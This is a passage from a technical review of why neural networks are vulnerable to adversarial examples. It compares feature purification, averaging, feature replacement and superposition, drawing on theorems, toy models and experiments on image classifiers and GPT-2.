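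Although the third stage stopped early, the network's robust accuracy rose from 0% to the level of a fully trained robust network before its features had changed much. So a robust network exists close to the clean-trained one, and adversarial training can reach it. This would be hard to explain if robust and clean-trained networks needed entirely different features.

Full-length runs need separate consideration because the principle is about what adversarial training does in practice, and people don't stop training as soon as accuracy reaches a target. If neurons only swap roles in a longer run, the principle could still hold, because the network would have the same features in a different order. One could check this by pairing each adversarially trained neuron with the most similar clean-trained neuron, using each neuron once, instead of comparing neurons by position. Low cosines after such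 matching would mean that the features themselves had changed.

Swapping is only a measurement problem, but slow replacement of features would limit the theory. Removing mixtures would then account for the initial gain in robustness but not fully describe the network that adversarial training eventually produces.

### Accuracy from random and clean-trained starting points

If clean training already finds most of each robust feature, its weights should be a good starting point for adversarial training. Allen-Zhu and Li compared random and clean-trained starting weights for ResNet-34, using an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Adversarial training reached 45.7% robust accuracy from random weights and 46.0% from clean-trained weights. Clean training alone gave 93.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

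The 0.3-point difference is within the sampling error, which is about half a point for each figure with 10,000 test images. The clean start therefore had no measurable effect on the final result.

That outcome is compatible with purification but is weak evidence for it. Given enough time, a network could also reach the same accuracy by discarding its clean-trained features and learning others. The final accuracy supports the principle only when read together with the cosines, which come from runs that stopped early.

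These 2020 accuracies probably overstate the network's true robustness because they come from a seven-step attack. Later networks are much more robust. One in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison reaches 71% at the same radius against a stronger attack.

The cosine results describe the change from a fragile network to a moderately robust one, so they may not generalize across the gap of about 25 points. Getting from 46% to 71% may take more than removing a small part of each feature. If so, a similar experiment on a recent network would give lower cosines, even with the lower layers frozen. Repeating the measurement at several levels of robustness would show whether the cosine falls steadily or stays high up to some point and then drops.

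### Counting the coefficients in images and perturbations

Cosines measure the size of the change but not density, the other part of the claim. Allen-Zhu and Li examine density using the Lasso reconstructions, which were sparser with filters from adversarial training than with filters from clean training.

A neuron that contains a dense mixture is a worse building block for a sparse image, because each use of it also adds small amounts of other features, which other filters have to cancel. Purification therefore predicts the direction of the result, but so does the simpler explanation that adversarial training makes filters smoother and more like parts of photographs.

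Microsoft Research shows the same CIFAR-10 images rebuilt with 4.05%, 2.89%, 1.90%, 1.10% and 0.44% of the coefficients. The images become greyer as the percentage falls.

A percentage also means little without the total number of coefficients. A layer with 64 filters produces 4,096 coefficients if it applies them at every fourth position across and down a 32 by 32 image, and 4.05% of those is about 166. If it applies them at every position, it produces 65,536 coefficients, and 4.05% is about 2,650, a little fewer than the 3,072 numbers that make up the image.

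For the layer with 4,096 coefficients, the data model would allow at most about 64 active directions, and the theorem on adversarial training at most about 28. The reconstruction at 1.10% uses about 45 coefficients, and the one at 0.44% uses about 18. If these counts are comparable, only the greyest images would be sparse enough for the theorem. The comparison is loose because learned filters overlap, unlike the theorem's directions, but it suggests that "sparse" is a weaker condition in the experiment than in the proof.

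The finding that perturbations against clean-trained networks are denser than those against robust ones also needs care, as the simple case of an orthogonal dictionary shows. There, Lasso takes the true coefficient c of each direction, moves it towards zero by λ/2, and drops it if it would cross zero:

u = sign(c) · max(|c| − λ/2, 0)

In the running example, with each perturbation rescaled to length 1, the perturbation against the pure network has 145 coefficients of about 0.083. The one against the clean-trained network has 145 of about 0.04 and nearly a million of about 0.0009. With λ/2 = 0.01, Lasso keeps exactly 145 coefficients in both cases, so the two look equally sparse. But the second reconstruction loses about three quarters of the perturbation's squared length. Recovering most of it requires a λ so small that nearly all of the million coefficients become non-zero.

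Using a range of values of λ makes it possible to compare perturbations at equal error. In the example, the theory predicts a difference of 145 coefficients against a million. A moderate difference in a real network would support the direction of the prediction but would not confirm its size.

### Low-rank updates

A different kind of test looks at the changes in all the neurons of a layer together. Stack their weight vectors into a matrix W with one row per neuron, and let ΔW be the change that adversarial training makes to it. An update of rank r has the form

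ΔW = B · A

where A has r rows and B has r columns. Every neuron's change is then a weighted sum of the same r directions, the rows of A, and B holds the weights:

Δw_i = B_i1 · a_1 + ... + B_ir · a_r

Purification in the two-layer model is very nearly a rank-one update. It subtracts a multiple of the label direction Mw* from each neuron's weights, so a single row, a_1 = Mw*, is enough to describe the change to all of them. With ten classes, there should be about nine such directions.

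In experiments in the paper's fourth version, low-rank updates were enough for adversarial training. The prediction that they would be enough could have failed, because a network limited to a few shared directions would have remained fragile if each neuron had to lose its own separate pattern.

The idea had already influenced work on language models. *LoRA* (2021), by Hu, Shen, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, introduced a widely used way to adapt a large language model by freezing its weights and training only a low-rank update. It cites the 2020 version of Allen-Zhu and Li's theory as a sign that low-rank updates could be useful for adversarial training, along with other reasons to expect low-rank structure.

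*LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* reports that very low ranks, in some cases a rank of one, were enough to adapt a language model to ordinary tasks, which don't involve removing a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Low-rank updates seem to be sufficient for many kinds of fine-tuning, so their success in adversarial training doesn't single out purification as the reason.

A low-rank update is also less restrictive than it sounds. For a layer with 512 filters of 4,608 weights each, an update of rank 10 has 51,200 adjustable numbers, about 2% of the layer's total. A deep network has dozens of layers, and small changes in each can combine into a large change in what the network computes.

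A low-rank weight update doesn't imply that adversarial training removed a dense mixture. The shared directions could instead add something useful to every neuron, or suppress one narrow pattern that many neurons picked up. Nor does low rank imply a small change, since a rank-one update can be arbitrarily large. A high cosine between the weights before and after training doesn't imply low rank, because each neuron could change slightly in its own way and produce a full-rank update. Purification requires a high cosine, a low-rank update, and shared directions that correspond to the dense mixture.

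Those directions can be checked against Microsoft Research's description of the dense mixture as strongly correlated with the average of a neuron's inputs and only weakly with any particular input. In the running example, with each input weighted by its label, the mixture has a cosine of nearly 1 with the average input and about 0.001 with a typical single input. For a layer of a real network, one could compute the same two cosines for each row of A, replacing the average input with the differences between class averages of that layer's inputs. If the rows lay close to those differences and far from individual inputs, the low-rank result would be much stronger evidence for a dense mixture.

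## What later proofs find under other data assumptions

Allen-Zhu and Li prove feature purification for sparse-coding inputs, and they raise the thresholds by hand during training. Any part of their account could therefore be specific to that setting. Later theorems assume clustered data or image patches instead. These theorems also show that clean training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. They differ on what a clean-trained neuron contains, and therefore on what adversarial training would have to change.

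### Fragile networks without a dictionary

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a training set instead of a dictionary. It has m points x_1 ... x_m of length √d, nearly at right angles to each other, with labels y_i of +1 or −1. A two-layer ReLU network of any width learns them by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By earlier theorems, once such a network classifies every training point correctly, its weights approach, in direction, a stationary point of this problem:

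minimize ‖θ‖² subject to y_i · f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i

Here θ contains all the weights and thresholds. Roughly, training favours networks that separate the classes with small weights.

Vardi and colleagues prove that every such stationary point is fragile. The attacker moves each point against its label along the direction

y_1·x_1 + ... + y_m·x_m

and a step of order √(d/m) reverses the output on every training point, provided both classes make up a fixed share of the data. On the same points, a different two-layer network withstands perturbations of order √d.

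The reason closely resembles the push along the label direction in sparse coding. At a stationary point, the weights of neuron j are

w_j = a_j · (the sum of λ_i·y_i·x_i over the points that activate it)

where a_j is the neuron's output weight and no λ_i is negative. If the points are exactly orthogonal, the inner product of w_j with the attack direction is a_j·d times the sum of those λ_i, so its sign always matches that of a_j. Every example that activates a neuron pulls it the same way along the label-weighted sum of the data. This step doesn't require sparsity, which helps explain why a universal direction keeps turning up under other assumptions.

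One example from these proofs bears directly on purification. It uses d points, one along each of the d coordinate axes, with half in each class and a separate neuron for each point. One network has weights 2x_j/d and thresholds of 1, while another has weights x_j/d and thresholds of 0. Both output exactly the correct label, +1 or −1, on every point, and the second is better by the small-weights criterion. With a million dimensions, the first network withstands any perturbation shorter than 500, but a perturbation of length 2.8 is enough to make the second fail, because a slight push along all the opposite-class axes activates half a million neurons at once.

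Every neuron in both networks is a pure feature, so purity isn't enough for robustness. The network also needs thresholds that keep a neuron inactive when its feature is absent. Allen-Zhu and Li set those thresholds by hand in the sparse-coding proofs, so they don't have to show that training would find them.

The theorem covers only training points, and at most about d/3 of them even when they are orthogonal. In simulations by Vardi and colleagues with up to d^1.5 points, a single small perturbation still reversed the output on every point whose margin was close to the smallest, and these points made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made little difference. The labels were random, so the attack direction was specific to the training set, whereas in sparse coding it is a property of the whole data distribution.

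### Clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to new inputs. Each input belongs to one of K clusters and consists of the cluster's centre, of length √d, plus Gaussian noise. The cluster determines the label, and the centres are nearly orthogonal. (K counts clusters, whereas k counts the active directions of a sparse-coding input.)

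A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of length √d/8. But gradient flow reaches networks that classify new inputs well and fail when an attacker moves the input a distance of order √(d/K) along the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres. The same vector, with its sign flipped where needed, works on nearly every input and against every network that gradient flow might reach, whatever its width. This vector is the counterpart of the label direction Mw*, and its success across networks supports Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation of why attacks transfer.

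The cluster model resembles sparse coding with only one active direction per input (k = 1). By the estimates for sparse coding, the mixture matters only when k exceeds about d^(1/3), so it would be harmless here. The clustered networks are still fragile because, like a linear classifier, they are sensitive to all K centres at once. The two results are compatible because the training rules differ, but they imply that a network can be vulnerable along the label direction without a mixture of the size that Allen-Zhu and Li derive.

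The proof by Frei and colleagues requires data with very high dimension or very little noise. With orthogonal cluster centres and a million dimensions, its assumptions allow about 1,700 clusters if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate, but fewer than two if the standard deviation is 1.

### Averaging instead of mixing

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, work out what individual neurons learn from clustered data. They assume exactly orthogonal centres, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, fixed output weights and very small starting weights. They prove that the weights of every positive neuron approach a multiple of the unweighted sum of the positive centres, and likewise for negative neurons and centres. Clean accuracy approaches 100%, but robust accuracy approaches zero at a radius of order √(d/K).

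After the first training step, every neuron assigned to a class is active on every training example of that class. The network is also about equally confident on all the examples, so their gradients are about equally strong. Each cluster therefore adds about the same amount to each neuron's weights, and no neuron specializes in one cluster. In sparse coding, the lucky neurons do specialize, because the rising thresholds silence them on inputs without their main direction.

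With ten clusters, five per class, an averaged neuron has a cosine of about 0.45 with each of the five centres it averages and nearly 0 with the other five, so it has no main feature for adversarial training to uncover. By contrast, a clean-trained neuron in the running sparse-coding example has a cosine of 0.99 with its main direction, and its dense mixture also includes directions that favour the opposite label.

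Li and colleagues also prove that clean training finds a robust solution when the labels identify clusters rather than just the two classes. Each neuron then converges to a single cluster centre, and adding up the cluster probabilities for each class gives a two-class classifier that is robust at a radius of order √d.

Fine labels alone don't guarantee this. Li and colleagues construct a network in which the weights of the neuron for cluster j are the centre of that cluster plus the sum of all the centres in its class. The network fits the fine labels almost perfectly but fails under perturbations with a radius of order √(d/K). Each neuron combines one main feature with a mixture, much like the neurons in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, but gradient descent avoids this solution here. Clean training therefore doesn't always produce mixtures. They probably arise only when many directions share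 a label, so that training pushes all the neurons along the same label direction.

The experiments on photographs support this only in part. Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. ResNet-18 networks trained on the original ten labels were more robust on the two-group task than networks trained on the merged labels. But training on ten labels isn't enough to make a network robust by the usual standards. Allen-Zhu and Li's clean-trained ResNet-34 was also trained on ten labels, and it had no robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

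The averaging theorem requires the dimension d to be at least of order K^10, where K is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is about ten billion dimensions if the hidden constant is 1. In simulations, averaging appeared with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, and raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000 didn't remove it. It depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights, so it may be less common in networks trained with larger values.

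Li and colleagues prove no theorem about adversarial training. In a simulation with a training radius of 40, about half the distance between two centres, adversarial training moved the neurons towards single centres, though less completely than training on cluster labels did, and the resulting network was slightly less robust.

### How the activation function changes the outcome

Averaging also depends on the kind of neuron. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the clusters, now with centres of length 1, and change the neuron's response to

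ReLU(⟨w, x⟩)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ordinary response by the (p−1)th power of the cosine between w and x, which shrinks the response more when the two are poorly aligned.

This could change which features a network learns. Suppose a class has s clusters, the noise is negligible and w has length 1. A neuron aligned with one cluster's centre responds with 1 on that cluster and 0 on the others, for a total of 1. A neuron aligned with the average of the centres responds with s^(−p/2) on each cluster, for a total of s^(1−p/2). With 50 clusters and p = 1, the averaged neuron's total is about 7, so it responds more strongly across the class. With p = 3, its total is about 0.14, so the neuron aligned with one centre has the larger total. The two totals are equal when p = 2.

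Min and Vidal prove that a classifier built on averages fails at a radius just above 1/√K, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters, while one built on separate centres with p of at least 2 withstands almost any perturbation shorter than 0.71. However, they construct these classifiers by hand. They conjecture that gradient flow reaches the averages when p = 1 and the separate centres when p is from 3 up to some limit, and they support this with a partial analysis and experiments. Li and colleagues prove the p = 1 case for exactly orthogonal clusters and fixed output weights.

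Thresholds and high powers both suppress weak responses, which may be why neurons specialize in Allen-Zhu and Li's model but average in Li and colleagues' model. If so, the clear main feature in the purification theory depends on the choice of neuron as well as on the data.

### Patches and the replacement of features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the idea that adversarial training corrects existing features. Yuanzhi Li, who co-wrote the paper, also developed feature purification with Allen-Zhu.

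Each input consists of patches, like small regions of a photograph. Each class has two features at right angles to each other. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust feature is weak but appears in many, like a faint texture. Every patch contains one of these features plus noise. The network applies the same filters to all patches, and its activation function is a smoothed ReLU that grows as the cube of its input near zero.

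Because of the cube, a feature's early growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch contains the robust feature at strength 2 and fifteen contain the non-robust feature at strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. A feature also grows faster the more of it the network has already learned, which widens the gap. The network can soon fit the training data with the non-robust feature alone, and the loss gradient fades before the robust feature has grown much.

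Adversarial training begins the same way. As the network relies more on the non-robust feature, the gradient attack targets it more strongly, until the perturbation cancels that feature in the training images. With a radius of 1.2, the perturbation can erase a non-robust feature of strength 1 but leaves at least 0.8 of a robust feature of strength 2. The network then learns mainly from the robust feature, which eventually dominates. In the simulation, this switch came after about 150 epochs. Li and Li prove that the final network is robust on nearly all new inputs.

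In Li and Li's account, the non-robust part of a filter stops growing during adversarial training and the robust part outgrows it, but nothing removes the non-robust part. A clean-trained filter points mostly along the non-robust feature and an adversarially trained one mostly along the robust feature, so the cosine between the two filters should be close to 0. Allen-Zhu and Li predict a cosine of at least about 0.8. However, the predictions concern different experiments, because Li and Li start adversarial training from random weights, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured how it changed filters that clean training had already shaped.

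The data models also differ, and this difference largely determines the outcome. Li and Li's model includes a separate non-robust feature in the inputs, as Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests. In the sparse coding model, the non-robust direction is a sum of individually robust directions, so a network can remove the sum while keeping the directions that compose it. Neither theorem can establish which data model fits photographs.

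Li and Li also tested real images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They rebuilt each image to match its hidden representation in either a clean-trained or an adversarially trained network, and treated the two resulting sets as non-robust and robust features, respectively. During clean training, networks learned mainly to classify the non-robust set. Adversarial training limited accuracy on that set and raised accuracy on the robust one. But the non-robust set contains whatever clean-trained networks respond to, which could just as well be sound features with mixtures added, so the result is consistent with adversarial training either correcting features or replacing them.

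### Carrying purified features to later tasks

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* applies feature purification to pre-training. If adversarial training purifies the hidden features themselves, later tasks that reuse them should benefit.

In the running sparse-coding example, suppose we keep the clean-trained hidden weights, mixtures included, and fit only a new output layer. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.048, the attack along the old label direction shifts each of the 145 active neurons by about 0.007. If the new labels depend on the dictionary directions in the same way as the old ones, the shifts add up to about 1, enough to change many predictions. If the signs of the new effects are unrelated to the old ones, the shifts mostly cancel, and their total is about 0.08. By this estimate, purification during pre-training helps most when the later task resembles the first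 one.

### Correcting, averaging and replacing

The accounts differ most clearly in how far a neuron's weights have to move to become robust:

| Data model | Clean-trained neuron | Robust neuron | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, Allen-Zhu and Li | One direction plus a dense mixture | The same direction without the mixture | 0.99 in the running example |
| Clusters, Li and colleagues | Equal average of the centres in a class | A single centre | 0.45 for five clusters per class |
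| Patches, Li and Li | Mostly the non-robust feature | Mostly the robust feature | Close to 0 |

Even an equal average of two features has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, which is below Allen-Zhu and Li's threshold. Their cosine measurements on ResNet-34 are therefore evidence against both literal averaging and replacement in that network, but only for the short adversarial runs they measured.

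The most general finding is that gradient descent learns a fragile network in all three data models, even though a robust one exists in each. An attacker can also work out a successful perturbation from the data alone. In sparse coding and clusters, a single perturbation direction works for nearly all inputs. In the patch model, the perturbation also depends on which patches hold the non-robust feature, so it transfers between networks but not to all inputs.

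The mixture of size k/d, by contrast, is specific to sparse coding data, because k is the number of directions active in each input. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) restates the formula but describes k as the number of image classes. Setting k to ten because CIFAR-10 has ten classes would therefore not give an estimate of the mixture in a CIFAR-10 network.

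Small weight changes during adversarial training are also specific to sparse coding. There is less evidence about what adversarial training does than about clean training. The cluster theorems cover only clean training, and in the patch theorem, adversarial training builds up a different feature.

One could test the three accounts on a real layer by writing each clean-trained filter as a weighted sum of the layer's filters after adversarial training with the lower layers frozen. If correction is right, one coefficient should be large and many tiny. If averaging is right, several should be of similar size, and if replacement is right, the fit should be poor. A good fit isn't guaranteed, because most layers in ResNet-34 have at least nine times as many weights per filter as filters.

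## Dense mixtures and superposition compared

The explanations so far trace a network's fragility to the features that gradient descent learns. Research on interpreting networks offers another explanation. If a layer has to represent more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this way of storing features superposition. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as the presence of a floppy ear, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space.

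### Three features in two dimensions

Their basic toy model squeezes a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Suppose there are three features and two hidden dimensions, b is zero, and the three directions have length 1 and point 120° apart. The inner product of any two is then −0.5, so the first output is

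x′_1 = ReLU(x_1 − 0.5·x_2 − 0.5·x_3)

and the other two follow the same pattern. When only one feature is present, the model rebuilds the input perfectly, because the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. When two features are present at strength 1, each comes out at 0.5. If features are sparse, such coincidences are rare, and the model has gained a third feature at little cost.

Now suppose that only the first feature is present, at strength 1, and an attacker wants to lower its output by 0.3. Without overlap, this takes a perturbation of length 0.3. With overlap, the attacker can get the same effect with a length of only 0.245, by lowering the first feature by 0.2 and raising each of the others by 0.1. The advantage grows with the number of features per dimension. When n directions of length 1 are spread evenly through m dimensions, a perturbation of a given length can change one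 output √(n/m) times as much as it could without overlap. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this factor is about 2.2.

Overlap isn't always harmful, though. In the triangle, each reading before the ReLU equals 1.5 times the feature's strength minus half the total strength of all three, so the strongest feature always gives the highest reading. A network that only had to identify the strongest feature would lose no accuracy by storing them this way.

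### Similar weights with different origins

Elhage and colleagues write the combined weights for one feature as (1, ε, −ε, ε, ...); without superposition, they would be (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). A clean-trained neuron in Allen-Zhu and Li's model is similar, with a weight of about 1 on its main direction and about k/d, positive or negative, on the others. In toy models that compute absolute values, Elhage and colleagues also found many neurons with one large "primary" weight and a few smaller ones. So one can't tell from a single neuron's weights whether superposition or the process that creates dense mixtures produced them.

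Dense mixtures and superposition produce small weights for different reasons. In the main theorems of *Feature Purification*, the dictionary is orthogonal and the hidden layer has more neurons than there are directions, so the mixture can't come from a shortage of dimensions or neurons.

Dense mixtures and superposition also differ in their patterns across neurons. Dense mixtures all follow the label direction, whereas under superposition each feature has its own pattern of small weights, which depends on its direction relative to the others. Subtracting one shared direction from every neuron would therefore remove most of a dense mixture but very little of the overlap between features in superposition.

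The two accounts also make different predictions about what happens when the network, the data or the training changes:

| Change | If overlap is the cause | If an accumulated mixture is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wider hidden layer | Vulnerability falls, and this source of it can disappear once every feature has its own dimension | The mixture stays at about k/d per direction |
| Sparser inputs | The network packs in more features and becomes more vulnerable | k falls, so the mixture shrinks |
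| Adversarial training | The network stores fewer features or rearranges them | The network keeps its features and loses the shared part |

The predictions for sparser inputs are direct opposites.

### Sparsity and width in toy models

Elhage and colleagues found that sparser inputs made their toy models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They allowed perturbations of up to 10% of the average input norm and measured how much these damaged the reconstructed features. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They derived the attacks from the weights because gradient attacks often failed when most of the ReLUs were inactive. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

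Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, varying how often each feature was present from 100% to 10% of the time. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, vulnerability correlated with the number of features per dimension at about 0.99. Under their main test, a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with features per dimension, but it dipped where the features had formed opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

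These experiments show that overlap can make a network vulnerable and that sparsity can increase the overlap. They don't count against accumulation, because the models reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, so there are no class labels and no label direction along which a mixture could grow. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also cautions that an attack formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

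Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add labels. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this evidence through a bottleneck. The average cosine similarity between the perturbations PGD found and those calculated from the overlaps was 0.97 with 6 classes and 2 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes and 30 dimensions. Adding classes without widening the bottleneck steadily lowered robust accuracy. When the bottleneck had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

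That last result of zero doesn't rule out a dense mixture, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that enough width cures the problem. The result depends on what counts as an attack. Stevinson and colleagues recompute the correct class after each perturbation and exclude cases where it has changed. The same rule would exclude the attack on the dense mixture in the running sparse-coding example, because that attack pushes the sum that determines the label far past zero. Allen-Zhu and Li still count it as an attack, because the label belongs to the original hidden vector and the million tiny changes look nothing like real coefficients.

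Width made little difference in simulations by Vardi and colleagues, which is some evidence that extra room doesn't help. But their networks learned random labels, so it is hard to say how many features they needed to store.

The accounts also differ on whether attacks transfer between models when features occur independently. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, attacks still transfer through the shared label direction. In Stevinson and colleagues' bottleneck networks, the arrangement of independent features varied with the random seed, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Real features are correlated, so transfer between image classifiers is consistent with both accounts.

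### Overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also put bottlenecks into vision transformers (a kind of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. For each attack, they compared the change in every class's score, except those of the original and target classes, with the change predicted from the overlaps between the classes' weight vectors. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10.

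Part of this pattern comes from the design. With a bottleneck of 2, the gradients of all ten class scores are combinations of the same two gradients, so any attack that raises one score must move the others in a largely predictable way. The correlation measures the structure of the attack, not how much damage overlap causes.

Their experiment without an explicit bottleneck is closer to ordinary practice. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the representation's effective dimension from 29 to 6 and increased the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can therefore create overlap in a layer that has plenty of room. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, by contrast, it doesn't change the relative size of the mixture. So one could compare the two accounts by varying the weight decay and measuring robust accuracy.

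### Whether adversarial training drops features

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training and found that it reduced superposition. Eliminating superposition entirely took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length, which they considered unreasonable. Gorton and Lewis studied the effect more closely by training toy models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with attacks limited to 10% of the input's length. This training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the non-robust model as in the robust one.

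They also found that the robust models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, and that the arrangement of the features looked strikingly similar before and after adversarial training. Some of the robustness may therefore have come from adjusting the features that the models kept, and not only from having fewer features with less overlap. Such adjustment is closer to what Allen-Zhu and Li describe.

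In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features. Elimadi uses the same toy model and counts a feature as dropped if its vector in W is shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained model dropped more features than the standard one at each of four sparsity levels, with features absent between 78% and 90% of the time. Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears there consistently. Both models dropped most features at much lower sparsity and kept all of them at much higher sparsity.

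In a further experiment, Elimadi labeled 30 of the 100 features robust in advance and multiplied them by 6.0, and labeled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied them by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels. The standard model dropped none at the two highest levels.

The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attack. The training radius was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.3 for this data. The weak features never exceed 0.2, so the attack was several times larger than it needed to be to erase or invent any one of them. Keeping them would barely help a model trained against such an attack. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features overlapped more with the others, but the printed formula, WWᵀ, gives a 20 by 20 matrix, which can't assign a value to each of 100 features. The formula should probably be WᵀW.

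In the sparse-coding model, no single direction is weak in this sense, because the theorem on adversarial training covers only perturbations too small to erase an active coefficient. The attacker gains by combining many directions, so the network can become robust without dropping any of them. Whether adversarial training drops features or corrects them may therefore depend on how strong the features are relative to the perturbation radius, much as it did in the patch data, where adversarial training replaced features.

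### Sparse autoencoders on trained networks

The directions that represent features in a real network are unknown, so researchers can't count them as they can in a toy model. They often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ImageNet ResNet-18 networks, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 5. Activations from the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct with the same number of dictionary elements.

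Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition, and say they have no hypothesis for another cause. But dropping features would lower the error even in a layer whose features don't overlap. Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions stores 400 orthogonal features, and adversarial training removes half of them. An autoencoder limited to 32 elements would then have less to reconstruct, although the layer had no superposition before or after the training.

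Removing a dense mixture probably wouldn't have the same effect, because the mixture in the running example is too weak on clean inputs for an autoencoder to detect. So these results suggest that adversarial training does more to ImageNet networks than purify their features, unless real mixtures are much larger than the one in the example.

They also found that a PGD attack on a ResNet-18 raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. These results fit an attack that spreads through overlapping features, but an attack that makes the network detect a different object should also activate that object's features.

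*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) extends the comparison to a language model. Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, on a billion tokens of text. One copy trained normally, and the other also trained against perturbations of its token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text. Afterwards, an attack raised the loss of the normally trained copy by 1.64 and that of the other by 0.36. Both still chose the correct one of two names to complete more than 99% of test sentences.

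An autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than one trained on the standard model. In the name task, 1,196 of its features were active at the relevant positions, compared with 1,612 for the standard model. This 26% reduction doesn't show that the robust model stores fewer features overall, because both autoencoders had 12,288 features and nearly all were in use.

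Elimadi then measured how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections were needed to reproduce its behaviour on the name task, with the remaining connections carrying values from an altered prompt:

| Share of the behaviour recovered | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The counts come from a coarse grid, so equal values may hide small differences. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models that passed the study's checks, and with a second text collection.

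The standard model seems to do most of the task with about 1,000 connections and the rest with a long tail of weak ones. Feature purification would predict something like this, since a dense mixture is made of many tiny contributions, but interference between overlapping features could produce the same tail. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to check whether the weak connections all push in the same direction.

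Elimadi cites *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) for the finding that adversarial training can also expand a model's feature set. If that holds up, adversarial training neither always reduces the number of features nor always leaves it unchanged.

### Dense directions without overlap

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, by Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), makes an unusual comparison by varying how dense the directions are without crowding them. Before classifying an image, they reduce it to a smaller set of numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the images vary most. Ordinary PCA directions are orthogonal, but each usually involves nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA limits the total size of the pixel weights, so each direction uses fewer pixels.

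The comparison used MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with a small neural network after the dimensionality reduction. Under strong attacks, accuracy declined more gradually with sparse PCA, and clean accuracy stayed competitive.

An ℓ∞ attacker's effect on a linear classifier grows with the sum of the absolute weights on the pixels. A weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has an absolute sum of 28. If it is spread evenly over only 50 pixels, the sum is about 7, so the safe radius is about four times as large for the same clean output.

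Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity helps against ℓ2 attacks too, but this doesn't follow from their setup. For ℓ2 attacks, what matters is the length of the weight vector, and sparse PCA still gives every direction a length of 1. Its directions also don't have to be orthogonal, so they may overlap more than ordinary PCA directions do.

The method with possibly more overlap was therefore more robust, which suggests that density can be harmful by itself. However, the result supports only part of the purification theory, because "dense" here means spread over pixels, whereas a dense mixture is spread over dictionary directions. PCA also calculates its directions from the images, without gradient descent on labels.

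### How to separate the two causes

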